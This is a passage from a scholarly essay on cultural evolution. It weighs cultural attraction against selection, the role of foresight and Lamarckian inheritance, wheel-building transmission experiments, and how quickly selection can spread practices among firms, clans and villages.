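Their first model has two attractors, which they illustrate with sharecropping contracts, under which a farmer pays rent with part of the crop. In Illinois nearly all such contracts either split the crop equally or give the landowner two shares to the farmer's one, even though the quality of the land varies widely. Simple ratios are easy to remember, so someone who sees a contract at 1.38 to 1 will probably take it for one of the familiar two. If people are also slightly more likely to imitate those with the 2:1 contract, selection favors that contract. In a simulation with 200 people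 and attraction ten times as strong as selection, everyone quickly ended up close to one ratio or the other. Strong attraction had created the discrete variants that selection needs, so the two contracts behaved like distinct replicators, and weak selection slowly moved the population to 2:1.

The result is correct, but it depends on Henrich and Boyd's assumptions. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, objected that attraction in the model is deterministic, so nobody ever crosses from one attractor to the other. If people sometimes do cross, the strengths of attraction and selection both affect the final mix. Claidière and Sperber also objected that selection in the model happens to favor one of the attractors. If farmers did best with a 1.4:1 contract, selection would still only decide whether the population ended up at 1:1 or 2:1, and the best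 contract would never become common.

In Henrich and Boyd's second model, each learner observes ten people, misreads each of them a fifth of the time, and adopts whatever the majority seem to be doing. If all ten do the same thing, the learner gets it wrong only about 2 percent of the time, because it is unlikely that half or more of ten independent readings are mistaken. Inaccurate copying by individuals can therefore produce accurate copying by the population. This works because the errors are as likely to go one way as the other. If people share a bias that makes them misread practice A as practice B 60 percent of the time, following the majority of ten strengthens the bias and raises the error rate to about 73 percent.

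In the third model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse than their model, by a typical shortfall α, but the results vary with a spread β, so a few people do better by luck or by a fortunate mistake. In the next round everyone copies the best of those. The average change per round is:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. If α is five times β, skill improves only when there are at least 84 learners, so twenty bakers would get steadily worse. If their mistakes became twice as varied, seven learners would be enough.

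So varied errors can help selection, which answers the claim that inaccurate copying rules out improvement. But in this model learners fall short by the same amount however much the practice has improved. With an attractor, the pull grows with distance, so progress stops at a + S/c. Whether culture can keep improving depends on which kind of loss learners suffer, and experiments are needed to find out. Learners also have to know who is best, and Morin points out that even hunters' neighbors may find it hard to tell good hunters from poor ones.

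### Special case or rival?

In 2014, Claidière and colleagues treated selection as one kind of attraction rather than as its rival. They list the types of item in a population and ask how much an item of each type adds to the numbers of every type at the next step. Selection is the case in which items add almost exclusively to their own type, at rates that differ between types.

Claidière and colleagues use the example of the word "data", which English speakers took from Latin and pronounced either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Suppose that each use of either pronunciation leads to five more of the same kind. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because learners adjust it to fit English, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 of "dar-ta". Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, so there is no selection between them in the ordinary sense. Yet "day-ta" rises from a tenth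 of a percent of all uses to 86 percent within 40 steps. The numbers are invented, as the paper makes clear, but they show how a variant can take over without leaving more copies of its own kind than its rival does.

Acerbi and Mesoudi object that the word "attraction" now covers every directional change, including changes usually called selection. They prefer a narrow sense, in which attraction means only the transformation of what people learn. They see nothing new in attraction in this sense, because Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book already modeled "guided variation", in which individuals modify a practice in some non-random direction and then pass it on. In their view, how much transmission preserves or transforms a practice is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case. First names pass from one generation to the next almost unchanged. The wording of *Cinderella* changes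 with each telling, although the plot survives. A Windsor knot has to be copied exactly, because one wrong move out of ten ruins it and the result doesn't show which move was wrong.

Morin accepts most of this but rejects equating attraction with guided variation, which treats learning by oneself and learning from others as separate processes. Medieval scribes did both at once. Many errors in their manuscripts began as corrections, when a scribe changed an apparent mistake to what he thought the text should say. Sometimes he was right, so the same habit both preserved and altered texts. A model that attributes preservation to imitation and change to invention can't represent this.

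Acerbi and Mesoudi have the better case on the definition of attraction. If selection is a kind of attraction, showing that a practice is an attractor does not establish whether rebuilding or selection made it common, which anyone assessing a selection explanation needs to know. Morin is right about the mechanism, and this matters in practice because a more careful scribe might correct more and so change more.

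### Later work

The two camps have since moved closer together. In 2021 Acerbi published a set of models with Mathieu Charbonneau, Miton and Thom Scott-Phillips, three researchers sympathetic to attraction. They showed that transformation in a shared direction can create and maintain a stable culture without copying or selection, and that it can work alongside accurate copying. They also looked for traces that would distinguish transformation from copying in historical records.

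Sperber's account relies on people having similar minds to begin with. Benjamin Falandays and Paul Smaldino (2022) asked where the similarity comes from when it isn't inborn. In their model, learners form categories from one another's behavior, and a population that starts with no common categories develops shared ones, which then act as attractors. An attractor can therefore come from a group's history, and two groups with the same inborn dispositions can have different attractors. This weakens the inference from a stable practice to a universal feature of the mind.

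In *Cultural selection*, Lewens argues that we don't need cultural selection to explain why practices become well adapted, and shows how an explanation can combine it with attraction. Combining the two seems right for most cases, but hardly anyone has measured S and c for the same practice outside a laboratory, so nobody can yet say how often the ratio is large. Morin suggests that the two sides disagree partly because attraction theorists mostly study religion, knowledge and oral tradition, while their opponents focus more on technology and institutions.

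### Institutions held in writing

Laws, contracts and manuals look like the best cases for replication, because anyone can copy a text exactly. People can still distort what they read, but the distortions don't accumulate if everyone learns from the original. Suppose a bakery's founder let the dough rise for 22 hours, the attractor is 12 hours, and each baker ends up halfway between the time they learn and the attractor. If each baker learns from the one before, the tenth baker's time is within a minute of 12 hours. If they all read the founder's recipe instead, they all settle on 17 hours.

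An old text can also bring back a practice that everyone has dropped and that an oral tradition would have lost long ago. In 1817 Abraham Thornton, an Englishman accused of murder, claimed the medieval right to trial by combat with his accuser. Nobody in England had fought such a trial for centuries, but Parliament had never repealed the law, and in 1818 the judges found that he was entitled to one. The accuser declined to fight, and Parliament abolished the right in 1819.

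Most people, though, learn an institution from colleagues and only occasionally from its text. A new clerk learns how the office handles complaints by watching the other clerks, so the practice can drift while the written rules stay the same. People also alter texts. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a study of messages that Facebook users passed on by copying and pasting, about 11 percent of which changed along the way. One message began "No one should die because they can't afford health insurance", and conservatives turned it into a complaint about government involvement in health care.

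An institution held in writing therefore has at least two values of c, one for the wording, which may be close to zero, and one for what officials do with it, which may be large. Selection among wordings depends on both. Two countries may adopt different rules on bribery while their officials go on treating gifts as their neighbors expect. The two rules will then produce much the same results, and anyone comparing the countries would have no reason to copy one rule rather than the other. Although the wording would be easy to copy exactly, selection would have almost no differences in performance to act on.

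## Intentional and directed variation

Critics of selection explanations argue that mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, whereas managers, legislators and engineers foresee, plan and revise, so selection has little left to explain in society. For example, officials who draft a rule on bribery want less bribery and choose wording they expect to reduce it.

The objection is hardest to answer when the critic grants that some selection occurs. Mutations aren't directed toward what an organism needs, so the fit between an eye and the light it receives must have come from the sorting of many variants over many generations. A bridge suits its load because an engineer calculated the load and chose the girders before construction. Some bridges fall down, and engineers then stop building that kind. But if 99 designs in 100 would have stood without this sorting, it explains very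 little about why bridges stand.

The economist Edith Penrose raised the objection against Alchian in a 1952 paper on biological analogies in the theory of the firm. She argued that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, even though we can understand it well as someone's attempt to do something. She added that firms try to change their environment as well as themselves. A bakery chain that persuades the council to ban market stalls changes the conditions under which all the town's bakeries compete. Alchian replied the next year that his argument did not depend on biology, which he had used only as an illustration.

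The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) and earlier work that people can reach results that natural selection can't. Under natural selection, a change that lowers fitness now tends to disappear, however useful it would become later. But a baker can close for three months, borrow money for a better oven and reopen with lower costs. Richard Nelson, Winter's co-author, is a friendlier critic. In 2006 he accepted that culture evolves in a broad sense, but argued that a theory of cultural evolution must include human purposes and the understanding that guides people's search for improvements.

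### Causes, bias towards success and inheritance

People who contrast planned change with random mutation often treat three independent claims as one: that new variants have causes, that they are biased towards success, and that members pass on changes they acquired during their lives.

Mutations have causes, such as ultraviolet light and copying errors, and some kinds are much more common than others. They are random only in the sense that a useful mutation doesn't become more likely because the organism needs it. The geneticists Esther and Joshua Lederberg showed this for bacteria in 1952. They pressed a velvet cloth onto a dish of colonies and used it to print the same arrangement onto several dishes containing the antibiotic streptomycin. Resistant colonies grew in the same places on each dish, so the bacteria must have become resistant before they were exposed to the drug.

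A broken thermostat in a bakery may turn the loaves darker. This new variant has a cause but no bias towards success. If head office uses market research to design the method for each new branch and forbids the branches to alter it, the variation is biased towards success, but no branch passes on anything it has acquired. If a baker with a bad wrist folds her dough in an odd way and her apprentices copy the fold, she has passed on an acquired change that nobody expected to improve the bread.

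Only the claim about bias directly supports the objection. A manager can have good reasons for a change that doesn't work, and a firm can faithfully pass on the wrong lesson.

### What Campbell meant by "blind"

Campbell, whose scheme of variation, selection and retention helped to revive selection arguments in the 1960s, preferred the word "blind" to "random". In a 1960 paper on creative thought, he used it for variation that meets three conditions:

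- New variants arise independently of the circumstances of the moment.
- A correct trial is no more likely at one point in a series than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect one.
- Someone who has made a mistake doesn't use its direction to correct the next trial.

By this standard most skilled work isn't blind. A baker whose dough is too dry adds water, using the direction of the mistake to choose the correction. Campbell accepted that people take such shortcuts, but held that the shortcuts came from earlier blind trials, since someone first had to find out that water helps. Hodgson and Knudsen take from him the narrower point that foresight must rest on tested knowledge, so people who launch something truly new can't assess its chances. They add that social change can be blind as a whole even when everyone involved makes plans. Each baker in a town plans her own shop, but nobody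 plans for ten of the town's twenty bakeries to make sourdough.

The argument about novelty doesn't show that people choose new variants no better than chance. A baker who can't say how likely a new rye loaf is to sell may still be much better than chance at choosing loaves that will, because a new loaf resembles others she knows well.

### Three replies to the objection

Plans often fail, and people then keep the ones that worked. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2009 on changes to the company's websites that staff had designed to improve a particular measure. The company tested each change by showing the old version to some visitors and the new one to others. About a third of the changes improved the measure, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. The staff knew their product, yet much of the improvement still depended on sorting the changes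 by their results. This was breeder selection, because the company chose the measure and decided which changes to keep. It is also an easy case for the reply, since a company can undo a bad web page in an afternoon, and nobody can test a hundred bridges or constitutions like that.

Another reply is that intentions, such as Henry VIII's wish to break with Rome, need explaining too. Hodgson and Knudsen use this point against the American economist John Commons, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that institutions evolve by artificial rather than natural selection, as farm animals do under a breeder. They answer that both kinds of selection fit one abstract definition, that the breeder's preferences also have a history, and that societies with deliberately chosen institutions still compete with one another.

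But as Henry's case showed, a plan can have causes without any selection among the institutions it changes. Campbell's version of this reply is better because it locates the selection in the trials that produced the planner's knowledge. A medieval mason's rule for the thickness of a cathedral wall may well reflect generations of collapses. A modern engineer calculates the thickness from mechanics, which physicists accepted after rejecting rival theories. That process sorted theories rather than buildings, so it doesn't support explaining modern buildings by the collapse of earlier ones.

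Defenders of generalized Darwinism also say that directed variation changes the speed and source of change but not its logic. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. If one new recipe in a hundred is an improvement, a baker needs a hundred trials on average to find one, and if foresight raises the chance to one in two, she needs only two. In both cases she tries recipes and keeps the good one. But if every baker foresees the best recipe and adopts it at once, the bakeries don't differ, so the covariance in Price's equation is zero and the whole improvement is transmission change.

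Elster's point about the oven is harder to answer because foresight in that case affects which results are possible, not only how soon they come. Bakers who changed their methods in small steps and kept only what paid off each month would never close for three months to install an oven.

### The dispute over Lamarckism

Nelson and Winter called their 1982 theory "unabashedly Lamarckian". They meant both that firms pass on acquired characteristics, a claim about inheritance, and that new variants tend to appear when a firm is in trouble, a claim about bias in variation. Hodgson and Knudsen use "Lamarckism" only for the inheritance of acquired characters, and argue that even in this sense the label is misleading when applied to society.

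Hodgson and Knudsen argue first that Lamarckism can't replace Darwinism. If organisms passed on everything they acquired, babies would inherit their parents' wrinkles. Something has to favor useful acquisitions over injuries, and they think only selection could. In society, however, people's judgment can do this. A baker who folds dough differently because of a bad wrist can teach her apprentices the normal fold instead. Hodgson and Knudsen could say that her judgment evolved, but that only repeats the reply that intentions need explaining.

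In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* (2011), whose title quotes the view he disputes, Hodgson argues against calling social evolution Lamarckian. He first distinguishes inheritance from contagion, such as the spread of fleas or laughter. This requires separating an organism's genetic instructions (its genotype) from the organism that develops (its phenotype). Lamarckian inheritance would require a change in the phenotype to alter its own genotype. In society, replicators correspond to the genotype and interactors to the phenotype. If ideas are replicators, someone who passes on an idea is copying a replicator. If ideas are features of the people who hold them, passing one on is contagion, like passing on fleas. Hodgson concludes that neither process is Lamarckian.

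Habits come closest to the Lamarckian pattern. Someone who imitates a teacher's behavior often enough acquires the habit, so behavior alters a replicator. But Hodgson calls this link "a causal cul-de-sac" because it only lets the learner repeat the behavior and plays no part in passing it on.

The economist Pavel Pelikan wrote in 2011 that he found this position hard to understand, since most evolutionary economists appear to agree that economic evolution is partly Lamarckian. In the same year, Mesoudi wrote that Hodgson and Knudsen regard cultural evolution as strictly non-Lamarckian. Hodgson replies that both misread him. He and Knudsen accept that an interactor's acquired characters can affect its replicators, and they object only to calling this Lamarckian.

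His critics still have the stronger argument about habits. Suppose a baker discovers that folding the dough twice improves it, does so every day until it becomes a habit, and then trains five apprentices. An apprentice's behavior may shape only her own habits as long as she teaches nobody, but the baker's daily repetition made the new fold regular enough to teach. A firm that rewrites its manual after a bad year and then opens ten branches with the new manual is an even clearer case of an acquired change being passed on.

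Hodgson is more convincing when he warns against too much Lamarckian influence. If a firm rewrote its manual after every bad week, chance events would soon wipe out what it had learned over years. The amount of Lamarckian influence matters more here than whether the change is called Lamarckian, because the amount determines how much is left for selection to explain.

### Faster wheels without better understanding

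If improvements come mainly from foresight, people's understanding of a device should grow as the device gets better. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that tested this with students in Lille. The device was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one meter long. Each spoke held a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and where the wheel's center of mass lies when it starts.

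The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Each student's payment depended on their own wheels and the next student's. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

On the last trial, the wheels of the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 meters per hour, taking about 29 seconds to travel the meter. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7 meters per hour, or about 25 seconds, and the fastest possible wheel took about 23. In four steps, the chains had closed about 70 percent of the gap between the first students' wheels and the fastest possible one. Understanding scores did not rise, averaging 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth, when guessing would give 3.3.

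In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at a similar rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one that was right about the weights' distance from the axle, 17 about the center of mass, and 6 about both. The other 18 theories were no help. Students whose theory was right about only one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

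In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon report a weakness in the understanding test. The test offered a third answer, "no difference", which was never correct, and students who expected each answer to be right equally often would have chosen it for about a third of the pairs. Osiurak and colleagues rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. In their experiment, understanding rose along with speed.

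The flaw probably lowered the Lille scores. A student who chose "no difference" for a third of the pairs and was right on about 69 percent of the rest would score 4.6. But the flaw doesn't easily explain why the scores stayed flat, because higher accuracy on the remaining pairs would still have raised the score, by about two-thirds as much.

A third version found both results. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran 18 chains in Gothenburg with 90 participants. They kept the ten original pairs but dropped the answer "no difference". Scores on the pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. The written theories, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels.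 Högberg and colleagues conclude that the experiment trains people to build wheels but the pairs test them on comparing wheels, which is a fair criticism of all the results based on those pairs. Their own measure is also weak in one respect, because later participants had read their predecessors' theories and some may have improved on an inherited sentence without understanding the wheel much better.

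Even so, the theories were getting better, which suggests that understanding can accumulate as technique does. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives an imagined example. One generation believes that arrows with hawk feathers fly best because hawks fly fast. Someone in the next generation realizes that the feathers work because they form a helix on the shaft, and that twisted turkey feathers would do the same. People can then use turkey feathers, which are easier to get, and reason about where to place them.

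Real bow makers have a partial understanding of how bows work. Researchers asked skilled bow makers among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, about the trade-offs in making a bow and compared their answers with engineering research. According to *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on that study, the results suggest that people can develop sophisticated technology without complete causal understanding.

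*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, concludes that cumulative improvement needs only selective copying of successful solutions. The wheel experiments support this for a device with two relevant variables, but they don't show that foresight is unimportant. The Lille students did not place the weights at random. Most of their wheels had the center of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where fast wheels have it, and the experimenters thought the students' intuitions sped up improvement. Derex and Boyd later stressed that they had never claimed reasoning plays no role. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) still treats it as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or only benefits from it.

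None of the three teams compared the students' wheels with wheels set at random. That comparison would be informative because random settings can produce fairly good wheels. A chain has 25 trials, and the fastest of 25 random wheels would on average beat about 96 percent of all possible arrangements.

### Foresight's share and sorting's share

The same comparison would help with institutions. Choose some measure of how well a feature does its job. Let b be the average score of proposals from people with no idea what would work, p the average score of the proposals people actually made, and f the score of the feature in use. Then:

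f − b = (p − b) + (f − p)

If b is the baseline fit, p is the fit of the proposals before sorting, and f is the fit after sorting, then foresight contributed p − b and sorting contributed f − p. Foresight's share of the total gain is (p − b)/(f − b).

Suppose a careless change to a website would lower sales by 2 percent on average, the staff's ideas leave sales unchanged on average, and the ideas the company keeps raise sales by 1 percent on average. Foresight then contributed two of the three percentage points between a careless change and the ideas the company keeps, and sorting contributed one. If we had used the existing website as the baseline b instead, we would have credited the whole gain to sorting.

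The sum also doesn't show how the sorting happened. A committee sorts proposals by argument before anyone tries them, while customers and courts sort them by results. The feature's success in use is part of the explanation only if the sorting was by results. Some of p − b may also come from sorting in an earlier period, as Campbell held.

West Germany's 1949 constitution is a good example of foresight. Under the constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's previous democracy, parliament could bring down a chancellor without agreeing on a successor, and Germany had about twenty governments in fourteen years. The 65 delegates who drafted the new constitution therefore allowed parliament to dismiss a chancellor only by electing another. In the next 75 years parliament did so once, in 1982, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt.

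We can't put exact numbers on b and p, because West Germany's stability also owed much to prosperity and to an electoral law that kept out small parties. But whatever the rule contributed, almost all of it was already in place when the delegates adopted the rule. The delegates chose among drafts by arguing over them. They had learned from Weimar, but a single failed republic is not a population of constitutions on which selection could act. Selection may help explain why similar rules then spread to Spain in 1978 and to Hungary, Belgium and Poland in the 1990s, if drafters there chose them because the German one seemed to have worked.

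The baker's dozen, thirteen loaves for the price of twelve, is a trade custom with no known inventor. Medieval English law fixed how much a loaf at a given price had to weigh, and courts fined or pilloried bakers who sold short weight. The usual explanation is that bakers, who couldn't make every loaf weigh the same, added the extra loaf to avoid these punishments. Another is that the extra loaf was the profit of street sellers who bought bread by the dozen.

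Suppose the thirteenth loaf was insurance against punishment. Suppose also that careless bakers would have stayed out of court in 60% of years, and that bakers who gave thirteen loaves to the dozen did so in 90%. If the first bakers had tried various habits without considering the courts, those habits would also have averaged 60%, and copying the bakers who escaped punishment would explain all 30 points of the improvement. If most bakers saw early on that an extra loaf would protect them, and their first habits averaged 85%, foresight would explain 25 points and copying only 5. No one would have designed the custom in either case, since bakers can each plan sensibly for their own shops without planning a custom for the trade. To tell the two histories apart, a historian would need court rolls from the years when the custom was spreading that show how many loaves each baker gave and which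 bakers the courts fined.

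## How much change selection can produce in the time available

If the thirteenth loaf spread because bakers copied those who stayed out of court, it needed enough years to spread that way. How many depends on its relative advantage, s. Suppose that for every successor left by a baker without the custom, a baker with it leaves 1 + s, counting imitators as successors. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of bakers with the custom to bakers without it by 1 + s. As the custom goes from 1 percent of bakers to 99 percent, this ratio rises from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is ln 9,801 divided by ln(1 + s), which for small s is close to:

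9.2/s

Ten years is a reasonable generation time for a firm. A week is far too short for a firm but possible for software, including AI systems.

| Relative advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | With one-week generations | With one-year generations | With ten-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 920 | 18 years | 920 years | 9,200 years |
| 3% | 306 | 6 years | 306 years | about 3,000 years |
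| 10% | 92 | under 2 years | 92 years | 920 years |

Most of the early change would be hard to notice. With a 3 percent advantage and ten-year generations, a custom that starts at 1 percent reaches only about 4 percent after 500 years and takes another thousand years to reach half.

Smaller changes need less time. For sourdough to go from 20 to 50 percent of the town's bakeries, the ratio of sourdough to yeast bakeries has to rise fourfold. To do that in ten years, sourdough would need a selective advantage of about 15 percent a year. If the change came only from closures, 13 percent of the yeast bakeries would have to close every year while every sourdough bakery stayed open.

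Short generations speed up selection only if the favored variant gains a meaningful advantage in each one. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* describes a hypothetical molecular machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a variant that does so every 999.99999 seconds. By the same arithmetic, the variant would need more than 40,000 years of uninterrupted copying to grow from 1 to 99 percent of the population.

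### Yudkowsky's argument about corporations

Yudkowsky wrote that post in 2007 in reply to Perry Metzger, who had argued that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure. He listed seven conditions that together produce enough cumulative selection to build complex adaptations:

1. Entities replicate.
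2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
4. The characteristics and the reproduction stay correlated.
5. Offspring inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
6. New members frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population.
7. All of this remains true through many rounds.

Genes meet these conditions because cells copy DNA so accurately that a gene lasts long enough to spread through a species before a second gene that depends on it arises. Yudkowsky gives 768 generations for a gene with a 3 percent advantage to spread through a population of 100,000. He uses the formula 2 ln N / s, where N is the population size and s is the gene's advantage. The result is larger than 306 because the gene starts as a single copy and has to reach everyone.

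At ten years each, 768 generations would take longer than writing has existed. Yudkowsky objects to the idea of corporate evolution partly because of the shortage of time and partly because he thinks resemblance between corporations fades within a few spin-offs. He adds that even if corporations copied themselves with digital accuracy, they would be at most ten generations into the "RNA World", the stage before DNA from which many biologists think life developed.

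Yudkowsky also compares how much information selection supplies to organisms and to corporations. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so a filter that keeps half of the candidates supplies at most one bit, and one that keeps 1 in 32 supplies at most five. He thinks natural selection has supplied organisms with thousands of bits, starting from random mutations. In a corporation, he argues, people propose designs that already contain perhaps a thousand bits, and bankruptcy adds only a handful.

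His contrast fits the arithmetic. A gene that spreads from one copy in 100,000 to the whole population supplies about 17 bits. A feature that takes 1,000 bits to specify would need about 60 such genes. If they spread one after another, this would take about 46,000 generations, or 460,000 years for firms with ten-year generations. Sexual species can be much faster because many genes can spread at once and combine in the same descendants.

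Luck eliminates most useful variants before selection can spread them. By Yudkowsky's figures, a new mutation with a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of taking over a large population, and about 94 percent of such mutations disappear while they are still rare. In a town of twenty bakeries with random copying, a new method with no advantage has a 5 percent chance of taking over. With a 3 percent advantage, its chance is only about 8 percent by the standard formula from population genetics, so selection for a slight advantage is hard to tell from luck in a population that small.

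### One round of selection, and firms that copy

Readers of the post disputed how much of social change the argument covers. One accepted that the seven conditions may be necessary for complex structures but pointed out that selection can matter greatly without building any. For example, if people built self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them after a time, and one machine lost this circuit, its descendants would keep multiplying after all the others had stopped. The commenter also cited the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of space colonists, in which an initially very rare type that burns up shared resources to spread eventually dominates the frontier.

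This reply is correct, and it also applies to ordinary firms. If two of a town's 20 bakeries have wood-fired ovens, and only those two survive a month without electricity, a single round of selection raises the share of bakeries with wood-fired ovens from 10 to 100 percent.

Another reader objected that a corporation's successful ideas can spread to other corporations without any reproduction. A third replied that few American companies had adopted statistical quality control, although W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it since the 1930s. The objector, who had said that other firms were likely to copy a good idea, then said only that they conceivably could. The Indian cotton mills learned almost nothing from one another, which supports the more cautious claim.

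But copying can shorten a practice's generation time to a year or less, because a rival can copy the practice long before the firm that has it closes or founds another. *The UFAI among us*, a later forum discussion, observes that corporations can also grow instead of reproducing and that they take ideas from one another on a large scale. If firms with a certain practice grow 3 percentage points faster each year than firms without it, the practice needs about 306 years to go from 1 to 99 percent of the industry, rather than 3,000.

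Yudkowsky's critics also proposed business plans, rather than corporations, as the unit of selection, following Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*. One reader thought that business plans met all seven conditions. Another doubted that people copy them accurately enough, because the same concept differs from one mind to the next. This doubt is reasonable for a general business model but weaker for software and documents, which firms pass on exactly.

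Yudkowsky therefore has the better argument about whether corporations are units of selection and how their complex features arose, but his argument is much weaker against the claim that selection made an existing practice common.

### How fast clans disappear

Many anthropologists have suggested that competition between groups explains customs that benefit the group as a whole, such as sharing food or fighting together. In a 1995 paper, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to test whether this could work fast enough. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports their finding that 18 percent of Mae Enga clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. Across the ethnic groups they studied, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7 percent.

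These rates are high, but the resulting change is slow. If every extinction happened to a clan without some useful custom, and the surviving clans filled the gaps in proportion to their numbers, the custom would take about 50 generations, or 1,250 years, to go from 1 to 99 percent of clans at the median rate. It would take about 600 years at the highest rate and about 14,000 at the lowest. These are minimum times, because in reality clans with the custom would lose wars too. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson themselves estimated that a single custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years, so this kind of selection can't explain changes that take a few decades.

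Extinction also rarely means that everyone dies. Most members of a defeated Mae Enga clan scatter and join other clans where they have relatives. They bring their customs with them, so counting lost clans overstates the strength of selection.

How much change selection can produce also depends on the scale of the groups that compete. Turchin, who explains the rise of large states by warfare, notes that New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, so language groups must seldom have destroyed one another. Clans mostly fought clans that spoke the same language. He attributes this to the mountains and forests, and contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where a few peoples repeatedly spread over thousands of kilometers. Selection among clans can't favor a custom that every clan in a language group already has, and selection among language groups was very slow.

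### How long companies last

Companies disappear faster than clans. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They dated a company's birth to its first reported sales in the database and its death to the year it stopped reporting. Half of the companies in a typical cohort were gone after about ten years, whatever their sector. Estimates of this half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, and the lowest came from a method that left out companies still alive at the end of the period.

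A half-life of ten years means that about 7 percent of companies disappear each year. If some feature halved a company's risk of disappearing, and new companies copied the survivors in proportion to their numbers, the feature would take about 265 years to spread from 1 to 99 percent of companies.

Most of these deaths were not failures, however. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 percent of them, bankruptcy for 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. A merged company's routines may survive inside the buyer, just as a scattered clan's customs may survive among its relatives. If a feature prevented every recorded bankruptcy and liquidation but no other deaths, it would need more than 1,600 years. That figure is probably too high, because another 28 percent of deaths were classed only as "other", and some mergers rescue companies that were about to fail.

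The figures also provide a check on Yudkowsky's estimate of a handful of bits. A listed company that has lasted fifty years has outlived about 31 of every 32 companies in its cohort, so its survival supplies at most about five bits.

Daepp and colleagues found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. If some companies had large and lasting advantages, the weaker ones would disappear first, and the death rate among the rest would fall. A constant rate suggests that lasting differences are small, or that advantages fade about as fast as weak companies disappear. The rate can't be exactly constant. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at this rate about 4,500 of 100 million companies would survive for a century and none for two, yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, went into liquidation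 only in 2006.

Listed companies are a small and unusual group. New firms have made up roughly 8 or 9 percent of all American firms with employees in recent years, and a slightly smaller share have closed each year. At that rate, the number of new firms equals the whole population about every twelve years, so a century contains about eight generations. For selection among firms alone to take a feature from 1 to 99 percent in a century, firms with it would need to average more than three times as many successors per generation as firms without it. Taking it from 10 to 50 percent would still require a large advantage, about 32 percent per generation.

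Generations of firms may be getting longer. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a 2022 paper, compares American start-ups from 1947 to 1954 with yearly cohorts from 1994 onwards, each of more than 500,000 companies. The postwar start-ups disappeared faster. The two sets come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but it fits other evidence that competition among American firms has slowed.

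### Imitation between groups

Norms can spread between groups without any group dying out. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) extends a standard model of imitation within one population to a population divided into groups. It shows that norms that benefit the group can then spread rapidly under plausible conditions.

Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, explains the model with a norm about drinking. People in one village drink heavily and mock anyone who doesn't, while people in the next village mostly abstain and shun drunkards. A lone dissenter does badly in either village, so both norms are stable. A few people in the drinking village notice that their neighbors are healthier and richer, and start to copy them. If enough of them do, heavy drinkers start to lose friends, and the rest of the village changes too.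 People in a third village may then copy this one.

Selection among groups depends on stable norms. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain that migration usually wipes out differences between groups before selection can act on them, but that groups can stay different when several norms are each stable once common. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, describe how selection among such groups can work through either extinction or migrants.

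Imitation can spread a norm much faster than extinction can, though how much faster depends on who meets whom. Suppose one village in a hundred abstains. If every abstaining village persuades one more every ten years, all hundred abstain after about 70 years. If the villages stand in a row and the norm spreads from the middle by one village in each direction every ten years, it takes about 500 years, which is still less than half of the 1,250 years that extinction needed at the median rate in New Guinea.

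Imitation also lets a group combine norms that arose in different places. A village can take its drinking norm from one neighbor and its irrigation rules from another. This reduces the time a complex set of institutions needs to evolve, for the same reason that sexual reproduction speeds up genetic change.

Collins asks whether this is group selection, since people in the newly converted village abstain because it benefits them individually. The answer depends on the stage, because the difference in success between villages starts the change and pressure to conform finishes it. As with the copying of sourdough, the first stage is also selection among norms if people copied abstinence because the abstainers were doing well.

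The model shows that fast change is possible but doesn't show that it was common. Richerson and colleagues themselves write that institutions changed almost imperceptibly through most of human history, and that people with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions. If villagers readily copied more successful neighbors, such differences should have been rarer. One likely obstacle is that people can see that a neighboring village is rich without knowing which norms made it so.

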